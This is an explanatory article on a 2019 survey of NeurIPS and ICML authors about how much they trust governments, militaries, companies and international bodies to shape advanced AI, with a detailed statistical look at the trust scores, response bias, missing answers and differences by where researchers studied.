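# Machine learning researchers' trust in institutions to develop and govern AI

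## Whom did the survey ask, and what did it ask them?

In autumn 2019, machine learning researchers trusted scientific associations and international bodies the most to shape advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the public interest. They trusted militaries, the Chinese government, Chinese technology companies and Facebook the least.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers whose papers had appeared at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked for views on topics including trust in institutions, AI safety research, openness in publishing and military work. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the systems that governments and companies now argue over come from it, and a fairly small community of specialists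 does the underlying research.

### Who ran the survey, and why

The six authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Cornell University, and Perry World House, a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. By GovAI's own account, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 within Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. In a notice about the change, GovAI said that Dafoe, then its director, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company, and that Oxford would not let him hold both posts. Respondents had rated DeepMind, among other companies, in 2019, so the move cannot have affected their answers, but it is relevant background for a paper published in August 2021. The funders included Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long interest in AI risk, and the Minerva Research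 Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense funds social science.

Zhang and colleagues had practical reasons for asking whom researchers trust. Employers compete hard for researchers, so an institution that researchers distrust may struggle to hire them. Researchers are also close enough to the technology to notice new risks early, and some take their concerns to employers and governments. Zhang and colleagues compare them to the experts who helped develop norms in the last century for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Political scientists call networks of experts whose shared knowledge shapes policy "epistemic communities".

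They also had in mind a 2018 petition in which more than 3,000 Google employees opposed the company's part in Project Maven, a Department of Defense project that used computer vision to support military operations. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Within months, distrust of one institution had changed what a large company was willing to build. This case is about influence and leaves open whether researchers' trust ought to guide policy.

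Earlier surveys of the field had mostly collected forecasts, such as the year machines would match people at most tasks. Few had covered governance, and even fewer had compared researchers' answers with the public's. The team could make that comparison because two of its members, Zhang and Dafoe, had put similar questions to 2,000 US adults in 2018.

### The people in the sample

The two conferences were NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Both are large, general and widely cited, and acceptance at either is a common mark of standing in the field. The team invited researchers whose papers were accepted at the 2018 meetings, along with authors from the 2015 meetings who had answered a survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that earlier survey, which went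 to 1,634 authors and received responses from 352 (21%). The 2019 team copied that survey's sampling frame, the list of people from which a survey draws, so that it could compare the two sets of answers.

The team emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents took a median of 17.4 minutes, and one in ten won a $250 gift card by lottery. Not everyone reached or answered every question, so the trust ratings come from 434 people, about one in seven of those contacted.

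Most of the 524 respondents lived in rich Western countries. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which used the same survey to study where AI researchers want to live, lists residents of 27 countries. The United States had 209, the United Kingdom 54, France 25, and Canada, Germany and Switzerland 22 each. China had only 21, and the team had no country of residence for 72 people. Although 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, only 12% worked there. The survey's results for researchers with Chinese degrees therefore largely describe people who have left China.

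### The trust question

The team asked respondents to suppose that certain organizations were in a position to shape strongly how advanced AI is developed and used. Respondents then said how much trust they had in each organization to do so "in the best interests of the public". They could choose among four answers, which the team scored as numbers:

- no trust at all (0)
- not too much trust (1)
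- a fair amount of trust (2)
- a great deal of trust (3)

There was also an "I don't know" option.

Scholars of trust usually divide it into parts, including capability (can this body do the job?), reliability and benevolence (does it mean well?). Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wanted to measure benevolence and integrity, and that they told respondents to assume capability. A researcher who thinks the United Nations means well but could never run an AI program should therefore give it a high rating. Some respondents surely let doubts about capability lower their ratings anyway, and there is no way to separate out that effect from the answers.

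The question does not define "advanced AI" or "the public." Someone in Zurich who rated the Chinese government might have taken "the public" to mean the people of China, the people of Switzerland or everyone alive, and could reasonably have given a different rating for each. "The European Union" is even vaguer. The authors meant it to cover EU government, institutions such as universities within the EU, or both, but respondents saw only the name.

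The full list had 21 actors, meaning governments, militaries, companies and other bodies. It included every company from the 2018 public survey, and the team added three Chinese firms on the advice of experts on China's AI industry.

| Group | Actors | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | US government; Chinese government | Everyone |
| Home institutions | Government and military of the country where the respondent does research | Respondents working outside the US |
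| Named militaries | US military; Chinese military | Respondents working in the US or China |
| International bodies | United Nations; European Union; an intergovernmental AI research organization similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Everyone |
| Western companies | Google; Facebook; Apple; Microsoft; Amazon; OpenAI; DeepMind | Everyone |
| Chinese companies | Tencent; Baidu; Alibaba | Everyone |
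| Other bodies | Non-governmental scientific organizations, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups | Everyone |

The survey software picked five actors from the list at random for each person to rate, which kept the questionnaire short. The 434 respondents gave 2,288 ratings, slightly more than five each, and most actors received between 99 and 134. Because the assignment was random, the people who rated Google should resemble the people who rated Baidu, so comparing the two averages is fair. But the ranking combines ratings from many overlapping groups of respondents, and simple probability suggests that only about 25 people rated both actors in any particular pair.

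The survey used a separate rule for militaries and home governments. It could show researchers outside the United States the government and military of the country where they worked. It did not do this for researchers in the United States, because the US government was already on the general list. Instead, researchers in the United States or China had an equal chance of seeing the US military or the Chinese military. Very few people in China answered, and researchers in the United States gave 56 of the 60 ratings of the US military and 60 of the 66 ratings of the Chinese military.

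The military scores are easy to misread because they come from different groups of researchers. The score for "the military of the country where they do research" leaves out everyone working in the United States, the largest national group in the survey. The scores for the two named militaries come almost entirely from researchers in the United States, and they are among the least precise because each is based on about 60 ratings.

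### How to read a trust score

An actor's trust score is the mean of its ratings. Google, for example, received 131 ratings with a mean of 1.35, between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount". Averaging treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Researchers may not see these steps as equal, but the same assumption underlies most surveys.

Had the software happened to show Google to a different 131 respondents, the mean would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error measures how far it would typically move. For a simple mean it equals

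standard error = s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around the mean, and *n* is the number of ratings. Google's standard error is 0.07. Working backwards, 0.07 × √131 gives a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is large on a scale only three points long. Researchers did not agree that Google deserved 1.35. Many trusted it a fair amount and many hardly at all, and the mean falls between them. The formula also shows why precision is expensive: to halve the standard error, the team would have needed four times as many ratings.

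A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, which for Google gives 1.35 ± 0.14. If the team repeated the survey many times under the same conditions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the group's true mean. Noise therefore accounts for most of a 0.1-point gap between two actors, but not most of a 0.5-point gap.

Each person rated several actors, and a trusting person tends to rate all of them generously, so one person's ratings are not independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by respondent, which in effect counts people rather than ratings. The 21 actors also make 210 possible pairs, so even if researchers trusted every actor equally, the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten "significant" differences by chance. In their regression tables, Zhang and colleagues used Holm's method,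 a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

The team's decision to replace "I don't know" and missing answers with the overall mean is more debatable. This makes the ratings look less scattered than they are, so the standard errors are a little too small. If the mean was taken across all actors, it also moves each actor's score toward the middle of the scale, especially for those respondents knew least about. Either way, the method is unlikely to have created the large differences between actors, and a mean across all actors would have shrunk them. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which limits the room for choosing a convenient method afterwards. But it did not release individual answers because it had promised respondents privacy, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without the "don't know" answers.

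### Who did not answer

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Response bias is the larger concern here because 83% of those contacted did not respond at all.

To check whether the people who replied differed from those who did not, the team gathered public information from sources such as personal web pages on all the respondents and a random sample of 446 people who had not replied.

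| Characteristic | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Current doctoral students | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| First degree in Asia | 39% | 43% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |

The h-index combines output and influence. A researcher with an index of 14 has published 14 papers that other authors have each cited at least 14 times. The shares for academia and industry add up to more than 100% because some people work in both. Respondents were more junior and more likely to work in academia than the people who didn't respond. Differences in gender and region were small enough to be due to chance.

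Some of these traits go together, since doctoral students work at universities and have had little time to collect citations. The authors put all the characteristics into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Working in academia and having a lower h-index still predicted a reply, but being a doctoral student no longer clearly did. The authors concluded there was no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

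The excess of academics in the sample seems to have had little effect on the trust scores. The widest gap in trust between academic and industry researchers, for any actor, was just under half a point. Correcting a surplus of 12 percentage points would move that actor's score by about 0.06, which is less than its standard error. The effect of seniority can't be calculated in the same way, because the published breakdowns cover place of study, place of work, type of employer and gender, but not h-index or career stage. It is therefore unknown whether well-cited researchers trust different institutions than their students do.

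A more serious gap is that the test compares the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents, but not their opinions. People who already worry about how governments and companies use AI may be the most likely to answer a survey about it, and their backgrounds could still match those of the people who didn't respond. Grace and colleagues faced the same problem in 2016, so they left the subject of their survey out of the invitation email. They still conceded that they could not rule out bias from things they had not measured. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their survey's response rate of 17% was higher than those of others they had reviewed. The 2016 survey is an exception, with a rate of 21%.

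### What the sampling frame leaves out

The survey covered only people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML, so even a perfect response rate would have left some groups underrepresented. Few of the people who publish there are industry researchers who build products and seldom write papers, or people who work on approaches to AI other than machine learning. The authors also suspect that theory is overrepresented relative to application. The survey mostly left out specialists in AI ethics and social scientists who study the technology's effects, though they might have the most considered views on institutions.

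Grace and colleagues noted that surveying machine learning authors seemed to make little difference to the forecasts in their own survey. A 2017 poll of AI and robotics experts by the computer scientist Toby Walsh had produced forecasts of human-level AI within a few years of theirs. But they added that groups of experts might still differ on other subjects. Forecasts of technical progress are a poor guide to feelings about the Chinese government or the Pentagon, so similar forecasts don't show that the groups have similar trust in institutions.

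Zhang and colleagues warned that they had captured views at one moment, and that events such as the COVID-19 pandemic could change them. People who cite the finding tend to leave out its date. In July 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Sentences to ponder* (2025), quoted the journalist Matt Yglesias on a "big study" showing that AI researchers trust international organizations and distrust national militaries. The quoted sentence does not mention that the answers were almost six years old.

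### One survey, several papers

The 2019 researcher survey produced several publications, but they share a single measurement of trust and are not independent evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports when researchers expected machines to match human abilities. It draws on the same questionnaire, sent to the same people, and reprints the same comparison with 446 non-respondents. It contains no trust ratings and refers readers to the 2021 article for them. The immigration study by Zwetsloot and colleagues also came from the survey. A 2022 conference abstract by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, again titled *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the trust results.

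The two papers count the people surveyed differently. The forecasting paper reports 524 replies from 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings, a rate of 20%. It treats 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey as a separate panel, with 84 replies, which brings the totals to 3,004 people contacted and 608 replies. It also mentions that a technical error left some questions out of some questionnaires, and that people completed a corrected version in March 2020. The 2021 journal article gives only the autumn dates and counts 524 replies from 3,030 people, including the older group. Its figures are the ones to use for trust, since the trust results appeared there.

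## Which institutions did researchers trust most and least?

Non-governmental scientific organizations (2.12) and an intergovernmental research organization for AI (2.08) were the only two of the 21 actors to score above 2, which stood for "a fair amount of trust". Ten actors scored below 1, or "not too much trust", and the Chinese government and the Chinese military scored lowest. The table gives the full ranking from the appendix to the article by Zhang and colleagues.

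| Group | Actor | Trust score | Standard error | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Non-governmental scientific organizations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | 0.06 | 104 |
| Top | Intergovernmental AI research organization (similar to CERN) | 2.08 | 0.06 | 114 |
| Top | European Union | 1.98 | 0.06 | 114 |
| Top | Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 0.06 | 103 |
| Top | United Nations | 1.74 | 0.08 | 122 |
| Middle | OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | 113 |
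| Middle | Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 118 |
| Middle | DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | 99 |
| Middle | Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 131 |
| Middle | Home-country government (researchers outside the US) | 1.33 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Middle | Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 117 |
| Middle | US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 113 |
| Middle | Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 108 |
| Bottom | Home-country military (researchers outside the US) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 106 |
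| Bottom | US military (US-based researchers only) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 56 |
| Bottom | Tencent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 116 |
| Bottom | Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 104 |
| Bottom | Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.05 | 131 |
| Bottom | Baidu | 0.50 | 0.05 | 134 |
| Bottom | Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.06 | 115 |
| Bottom | Chinese military (US-based researchers only) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 60 |

The three groups roughly follow the article's description of high, moderate and low trust. The averages of all the ratings in each group are about 1.96, 1.23 and 0.58, respectively.

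The table excludes the few ratings of the US and Chinese militaries from researchers in China. Including them lowers the US military's score to 0.68 and raises the Chinese military's to 0.38, equal to the Chinese government's. That increase comes from only six people's ratings, so the Chinese military ranking alone in last place means very little.

### What the top-rated names refer to

Respondents rated "non-governmental scientific organizations" as a category, with AAAI, a scientific society for the field, as the only example. The team's 2018 questionnaire for the American public, reprinted in GovAI's *Appendix B*, described AAAI as a body that promotes AI research and the responsible use of AI. Machine learning researchers didn't need that explanation, and for many of them, AAAI is run by people like themselves.

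The Partnership on AI has a mixed membership and no power to make rules for anyone. Respondents saw a description of its membership next to its name.

The intergovernmental research organization was hypothetical. The questionnaire asked about "an intergovernmental AI research organization (similar to CERN)", and AI had no equivalent of CERN in 2019. The article's charts use the label "Intergovernmental research organizations (e.g., CERN)", which could be misread as referring to existing bodies. Respondents could only judge the idea, probably by thinking of CERN's reputation. Its score of 2.08 is not quite comparable with Google's 1.35, because a hypothetical organization has no record of overspending, hiding failures or taking contracts that its staff objected to.

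### What the scores mean in words

"High trust" here means about "a fair amount". No actor scored close to 3, "a great deal of trust". Only the five top-rated bodies scored above the scale's midpoint of 1.5, which is halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount". OpenAI, the most trusted company, scored exactly 1.5. Zhang and colleagues write of "moderate trust in most Western tech companies", which is fair for OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google. But the seven Western companies together averaged only 1.18, because Apple, Amazon and Facebook lowered the average. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.58.

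The article does not report how many people chose each answer to the trust question, but the means put a lower limit on the share who chose 0, "no trust at all". Every other answer was at least 1, so the share of non-zero answers cannot be larger than the mean. The Chinese government's mean was 0.38, so at least 62% of those who rated it chose 0. The same reasoning gives at least 50% for Baidu and at least 42% for Facebook.

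A similar limit applies at the top of the ranking. If *q* is the share of researchers who answered 2 or 3, the mean can be at most 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. A mean of 2.12 therefore requires *q* to be at least 56%, so a majority had at least a fair amount of trust in scientific organizations. OpenAI's mean of 1.50 is consistent with any share from 25% to 75%, so it could reflect moderate trust among most researchers or a split between those with high trust and those with little.

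Researchers were fairly close to agreement about scientific organizations but more divided about the UN, although it is also in the top group. The standard deviations implied by the standard errors, a rough measure of disagreement, are about 0.6 for scientific organizations and about 0.9 for both the UN and DeepMind.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Zhang and colleagues used an F-test to check whether researchers trusted all 21 actors equally. The test compares the variation between the actors' mean scores with the variation expected from chance alone. Equal trust would give a value of about 1, but they found 70, a result that would almost never occur if trust were equal. The test doesn't show which particular gaps between actors are real.

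When two separate groups of people rate two actors, the standard error of the difference is

standard error of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. For the EU and the UN this is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. The gap between them is 0.24, or 2.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.010. If researchers trusted the two bodies equally, a gap at least this wide would turn up in about one survey in a hundred. The simple formula gives a slightly weaker result, about 0.015. It treats the two sets of raters as entirely separate, whereas the team's regression allowed for the people who rated both.

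Researchers probably trusted the EU more than the UN, but how much more is unclear because the interval includes both a trivial gap and a large one. The result also depends on treating this pair as a single planned comparison. The top five bodies make ten pairs, and a p-value of 0.010 would not have been significant if the team had applied Holm's correction to all ten. The 0.38 gap between scientific organizations and the UN is wide enough to remain significant after that correction.

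The same calculation for scientific organizations and the research organization gives a difference of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.08. The interval runs from −0.13 to 0.21, so either could be ahead. OpenAI led DeepMind by 0.13 with a standard error of 0.12. That interval also includes zero, so these data don't show which of the two companies researchers trusted more.

The next table gives the formula's results for these pairs and some others. These results are approximate because the published scores and standard errors are rounded. The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

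| Higher-rated actor | Lower-rated actor | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organizations | Research organization | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.21 |
| European Union | United Nations | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| United Nations | OpenAI | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.46 |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Google | Apple | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
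| Home-country government | Home-country military | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Amazon | Home-country military | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Amazon | Facebook | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| Tencent | Chinese government | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| Facebook | Alibaba | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.16 |

The differences between the groups as wholes are reliable. Their average scores are about 0.7 apart, many times the standard error of any group average, and sampling noise could not plausibly put the Chinese government near the EU. Many rankings within the groups and the exact borders between them are uncertain. The UN's lead over OpenAI is barely statistically significant, and the border between Amazon and the home-country militaries could just as well be drawn above Amazon or below the US military. The middle group also splits in two, with OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and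 the home-country governments scoring between 1.33 and 1.50, and Apple, the US government and Amazon scoring around 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared the least trusted actors more formally, using a regression that measured every actor against Alibaba, an arbitrary baseline. After Holm's correction, 14 actors scored significantly higher than Alibaba, while Tencent, Facebook, Baidu, the US military, the Chinese government and the Chinese military did not differ significantly from it. Actors in this second group can still differ from one another. Of Tencent and the Chinese government, one scored slightly above Alibaba and the other slightly below, and the gap between the two is large enough to reflect a real difference.

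The article also states that researchers rated the Chinese companies significantly below every American company except Facebook. The evidence for this is weakest for Tencent and Amazon, whose ratings differ by 0.19 with a standard error of 0.08. That difference is significant at the 5% level on its own but might not be after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is much stronger for Baidu and Alibaba, and for any of the Chinese companies compared with Microsoft or Google.

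Researchers trusted Facebook about as little as they trusted the large Chinese technology companies. Facebook scored only about 0.01 higher than Alibaba, a gap that a single respondent rating Alibaba one step higher could have nearly erased. Press coverage tended to focus on the ranking. Biometric Update's *AI researchers won't be playing 'trust fall' with Facebook. Or China* correctly reported that the only organizations researchers trusted less than Facebook were the Chinese government, the Chinese military, Baidu and Alibaba.

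### What happened to the "I don't know" answers?

Zhang and colleagues replaced "I don't know" and skipped answers with an "overall mean", and the effect on the scores depends on which mean they used. The mean across all actors, about 1.17, would have pulled the scores toward the middle, while each actor's own mean would have left them unchanged.

A reader can work out which value was used to fill in "don't know" answers from the smallest subgroups in the appendix. Six researchers with first degrees from Europe were asked about the Chinese military, and their mean was 0.23. Six whole-number answers cannot produce that mean, because a total of 1 gives 0.17 and a total of 2 gives 0.33. If five people's answers added up to 1 and the sixth person did not know, filling the gap with 0.38, the Chinese military's own mean, gives 1.38 / 6 = 0.23. Filling it with 1.17 would give 0.36 if the five answers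 added up to 1, or 0.20 if they added up to 0.

Nine researchers with first degrees from China gave DeepMind a mean rating of 1.60, which nine whole numbers cannot produce either. Eight answers totaling 13, plus DeepMind's overall mean of 1.37, average 1.60. The team therefore seems to have filled each blank with that actor's overall mean, which would not have changed the overall scores in the ranking.

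The standard errors are another matter. A filled-in answer sits exactly at the mean, so it adds nothing to the scatter, yet it counts as one more rating. Suppose a share *m* of the answers to an item are blanks. Filling them in multiplies the variance by 1 − *m*, and the calculation also uses *n* ratings where only (1 − *m*)*n* exist. Together the two errors give

published standard error ≈ (1 − *m*) × correct standard error

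If 5% of the answers were blank, a published standard error of 0.06 should be about 0.063, which hardly matters. If 20% were blank, it should be 0.075. The EU's lead over the UN would then fall from 2.4 standard errors to about 1.9 and would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The article does not report how many of the trust ratings were blank. Elsewhere in the survey, 3% of respondents said they did not know whether AI safety research deserves more priority, and 6% said they did not know whether institutions should review the possible harms of research before publishing it. The team's stated rule was to add a marker for blanks to any analysis in which they exceeded 10% of the values, and the trust regressions contain no such marker. If the team kept to its rule, blanks made up at most 10% of the trust ratings overall, though the share could have been higher for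 particular actors.

The published standard errors could be noticeably too small for some actors, most likely the little-known ones. In GovAI's 2018 public survey, 11% to 15% of Americans answered "I don't know" for familiar names such as Microsoft and Facebook, compared with 18% to 23% for the Partnership on AI and for the items that used CERN, AAAI and OpenAI as examples. Researchers knew these names far better than the public did, but some may still have had no view on the Partnership on AI or on Tencent.

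The public survey also shows that the other way of filling in missing answers can change a score. Americans who gave an opinion on whether Facebook would develop AI in the public interest averaged 0.79. The published score is 0.85, which is consistent with replacing missing answers with a value close to the average for all actors. The 0.06 difference is small, but as large as many of the standard errors in the researchers' ranking.

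For their approach to missing answers, Zhang and colleagues cite the standard operating procedures of Green Lab, a Columbia University group that runs political science experiments. The procedures recommend filling gaps with the overall mean when no more than 10% of the values are missing, but this advice is for covariates, the background facts about participants that analysts use to sharpen an estimate. Trust ratings are outcomes, and when outcomes are missing, the lab first checks whether the gaps differ between the groups in an experiment. If they do, it may calculate how far the result could move under extreme assumptions about the missing answers.

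Under extreme assumptions, blank answers could reverse the order of the UN and OpenAI. If 5% of the answers about each were blank, and everyone who left them blank had no trust in the UN or a great deal of trust in OpenAI, the UN would fall from 1.74 to 1.65 and OpenAI would rise from 1.50 to about 1.58, leaving the UN ahead. With 10% blank, the two could change places, at 1.57 and 1.65. Such a lopsided pattern is unlikely, and even then the top and bottom groups would stay far apart, but the possibility is another reason not to rely on the border between the UN and OpenAI.

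### Why might researchers have ranked them this way?

In the 2022 summary of their article, Zhang and colleagues call the top-rated bodies "more neutral, scientific organizations" and add that these bodies played a fairly small part in AI at the time. They did not test whether neutrality explained the high scores. In the questionnaire, respondents could explain their view of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military contract, but not their trust ratings. Any explanation of the ranking is therefore a guess based on the order of the institutions.

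The neutrality explanation fits scientific societies and a shared laboratory well. It fits the EU less well, since the EU makes laws and has its own economic interests, yet its score was close to theirs. The Partnership on AI's score of 1.89 is also hard to explain this way, because its members include technology companies, and Western technology companies averaged only 1.18. Researchers may have thought that academics and civil society groups would keep the companies honest, or they may have known little about the Partnership and liked the description.

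A second possible explanation, that researchers distrust organizations that exist to make money, fits the scores only partly. OpenAI scored highest among the companies. It began as a non-profit and in March 2019, six months before the survey, announced a "capped-profit" structure, a hybrid of non-profit and for-profit. Its non-profit origins may have helped its score, but Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, scored only 0.07 lower. Distrust of the profit motive also does little to explain why companies' scores differed so much, or why the US government, which is not run for profit, scored 0.41 below Google.

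Coercive power would explain the low scores for militaries. Researchers outside the United States rated their home governments at 1.33 and their home militaries at 0.83, and Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference. Both ratings concern the same countries, so feelings about particular countries cannot easily explain the gap.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents' concern was the use of force. When the team asked about AI researchers working for the military or intelligence agencies of the respondent's own country, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without a human. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, and on average respondents leaned slightly in favor of it. Some 59% supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and 9% opposed it. The article does not report whether the people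 who most opposed weapons work also trusted militaries least, so the link between the two is an inference. Concern about force also doesn't explain why Facebook scored below the US military.

Recent scandal is a more likely explanation for Facebook's score. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook and Google both earn most of their money from advertising that relies on personal data, and both employed many well-known machine learning researchers, but Google scored 0.77 higher. Neither the business model nor unfamiliarity can explain a gap that wide, whereas a damaged reputation could. However, this compares only two companies, which also differed in other ways, including their leadership and products.

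Respondents may have given Chinese companies low scores because they distrusted the Chinese government and assumed it could direct the companies. They may also have known the companies mainly from Western news coverage. Researchers who had studied in China rated all three companies higher than those who had studied in the United States did, so background plays some part.

Respondents may also have favored institutions that resemble their own. Researchers make many of the decisions in a scientific society or an international laboratory, so a high rating for either partly reflects trust in colleagues. This would produce much the same ranking at the top as a preference for neutrality.

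These explanations overlap too much for ratings of 21 actors to separate them. The Chinese military is coercive, secretive and part of an authoritarian state, while AAAI is scientific, non-profit and familiar. A better test would describe invented organizations to researchers and randomly vary one feature at a time, such as who funds them, which country hosts them or whether they work with the armed forces. The average change in trust when a feature changed would show how much it mattered.

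## Did researchers from different countries and workplaces agree?

Researchers agreed about most institutions but disagreed sharply about Chinese ones. Those with a first degree from the United States gave the Chinese government a mean trust rating of 0.14, compared with 1.30 among those with a first degree from China. No other gap in the survey between regions or types of employer was nearly as wide.

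The team used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to background, but could not find it for about 15% of researchers. People usually take a first degree in or near the country where they grew up, though it does not establish citizenship.

### First degrees from China and the United States

Only 27 of the people who rated the Chinese government had American first degrees, and only 14 had Chinese ones. If one of those 14 had answered one step lower on the scale, the group's mean would have dropped by 0.07. Even so, the gap of 1.16 is almost seven times its standard error, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 1.50.

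The next table compares the two groups' ratings of this and other actors. The number of ratings is in brackets, and the standard errors of the differences come from the same approximate formula as before.

| Actor | US first degree | Chinese first degree | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) | +1.16 | 0.17 |
| Tencent | 0.54 (23) | 1.59 (17) | +1.05 | 0.19 |
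| Alibaba | 0.41 (32) | 1.31 (18) | +0.90 | 0.22 |
| Chinese military | 0.27 (24) | 1.01 (16) | +0.74 | 0.26 |
| Apple | 1.00 (31) | 1.67 (15) | +0.67 | 0.22 |
| Baidu | 0.44 (32) | 1.00 (19) | +0.56 | 0.21 |
| Facebook | 0.55 (23) | 1.10 (16) | +0.55 | 0.20 |
| Microsoft | 1.38 (30) | 1.90 (16) | +0.52 | 0.21 |
| Research organization (similar to CERN) | 2.13 (25) | 2.09 (12) | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) | −0.08 | 0.24 |
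| Partnership on AI | 2.13 (22) | 1.80 (22) | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| US military | 0.92 (17) | 0.56 (15) | −0.36 | 0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues report that US-educated researchers trusted all five Chinese actors significantly less than China-educated researchers did. The gaps for the Chinese government, Tencent and Alibaba would easily remain significant after correcting for 21 comparisons, but those for the Chinese military and Baidu would not, at 2.8 and 2.7 standard errors.

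Researchers educated in China and those educated in the US probably differ more in their trust in the Chinese government than the published averages show. The team seems to have filled in missing ratings with the overall average for the Chinese government, 0.38, which pulls the two groups' averages together. The published average for the 14 China-educated researchers is 1.30. Fourteen whole-number ratings cannot produce that average, but 11 ratings totaling 17 and three blanks filled with 0.38 can. If so, the China-educated researchers who gave an opinion averaged about 1.55. By the same arithmetic, at least two of the 27 ratings from US-educated researchers were blanks. China-educated researchers may have been more reluctant to rate the Chinese state, but three blanks are too few to tell.

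National loyalty does not explain these scores well. China-educated researchers rated Microsoft above Tencent and Facebook slightly above Baidu. They gave the US government almost the same score as US-educated researchers did. They gave the Chinese government a modest 1.30, about the same as the 1.33 that researchers outside the United States gave their home governments.

### Chinese and Western companies

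To compare the two groups' trust in companies, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to 440 ratings from 159 people:

trust = 0.457 + 0.707 × *W* + 0.831 × *C* − 0.437 × *W* × *C*

*W* is 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one. *C* is 1 for a researcher with a Chinese first degree and 0 for one with an American first degree. The last term, an interaction, lets the gap between Western and Chinese companies differ between the two groups of researchers. Setting *W* and *C* to each of the four combinations of 0 and 1 gives the four means.

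| First degree | Chinese companies | Western companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.457 | 0.457 + 0.707 = 1.164 | 0.707 |
| China | 0.457 + 0.831 = 1.288 | 0.457 + 0.707 + 0.831 − 0.437 = 1.558 | 0.270 |

US-educated researchers trusted Western companies much more than Chinese ones (1.16 against 0.46), while the gap was smaller among China-educated researchers (1.56 against 1.29). The China-educated group trusted both kinds of company more than the US-educated group did, by 0.83 points for Chinese companies and 0.39 for Western ones. All seven Western companies scored higher among China-educated researchers, although the differences for Amazon, DeepMind and Google could easily be due to chance.

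The interaction of −0.437 has a standard error of 0.154, which implies a p-value of about 0.005. The article's text reports p < 0.001, but the appendix marks it only as below 0.01. The result is still good evidence that the two groups differ. The evidence that China-educated researchers preferred Western companies at all is weaker. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.13 for their gap of 0.27, so the 95% interval starts barely above zero.

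### Where people studied, where they worked

Another regression covered all 21 actors and every respondent who rated them. It compared how high each group's ratings were overall, controlling for which actors each respondent was shown and for gender, place of study, place of work and type of job. Researchers educated in the United States gave ratings 0.36 lower on average than those educated in China. The difference was 0.32 for those educated in Europe and 0.40 for those educated elsewhere. All three differences are statistically significant after Holm's correction.

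Overall trust was not significantly associated with place of work or type of job. Researchers working in the United States scored 0.005 points higher than those working in China, and researchers working in Europe scored 0.046 points lower. But the standard errors are about 0.13 because few respondents worked in China, the comparison group, so there could still be a difference of a quarter of a point. Men's ratings were 0.12 points higher than other respondents', which could also be due to chance.

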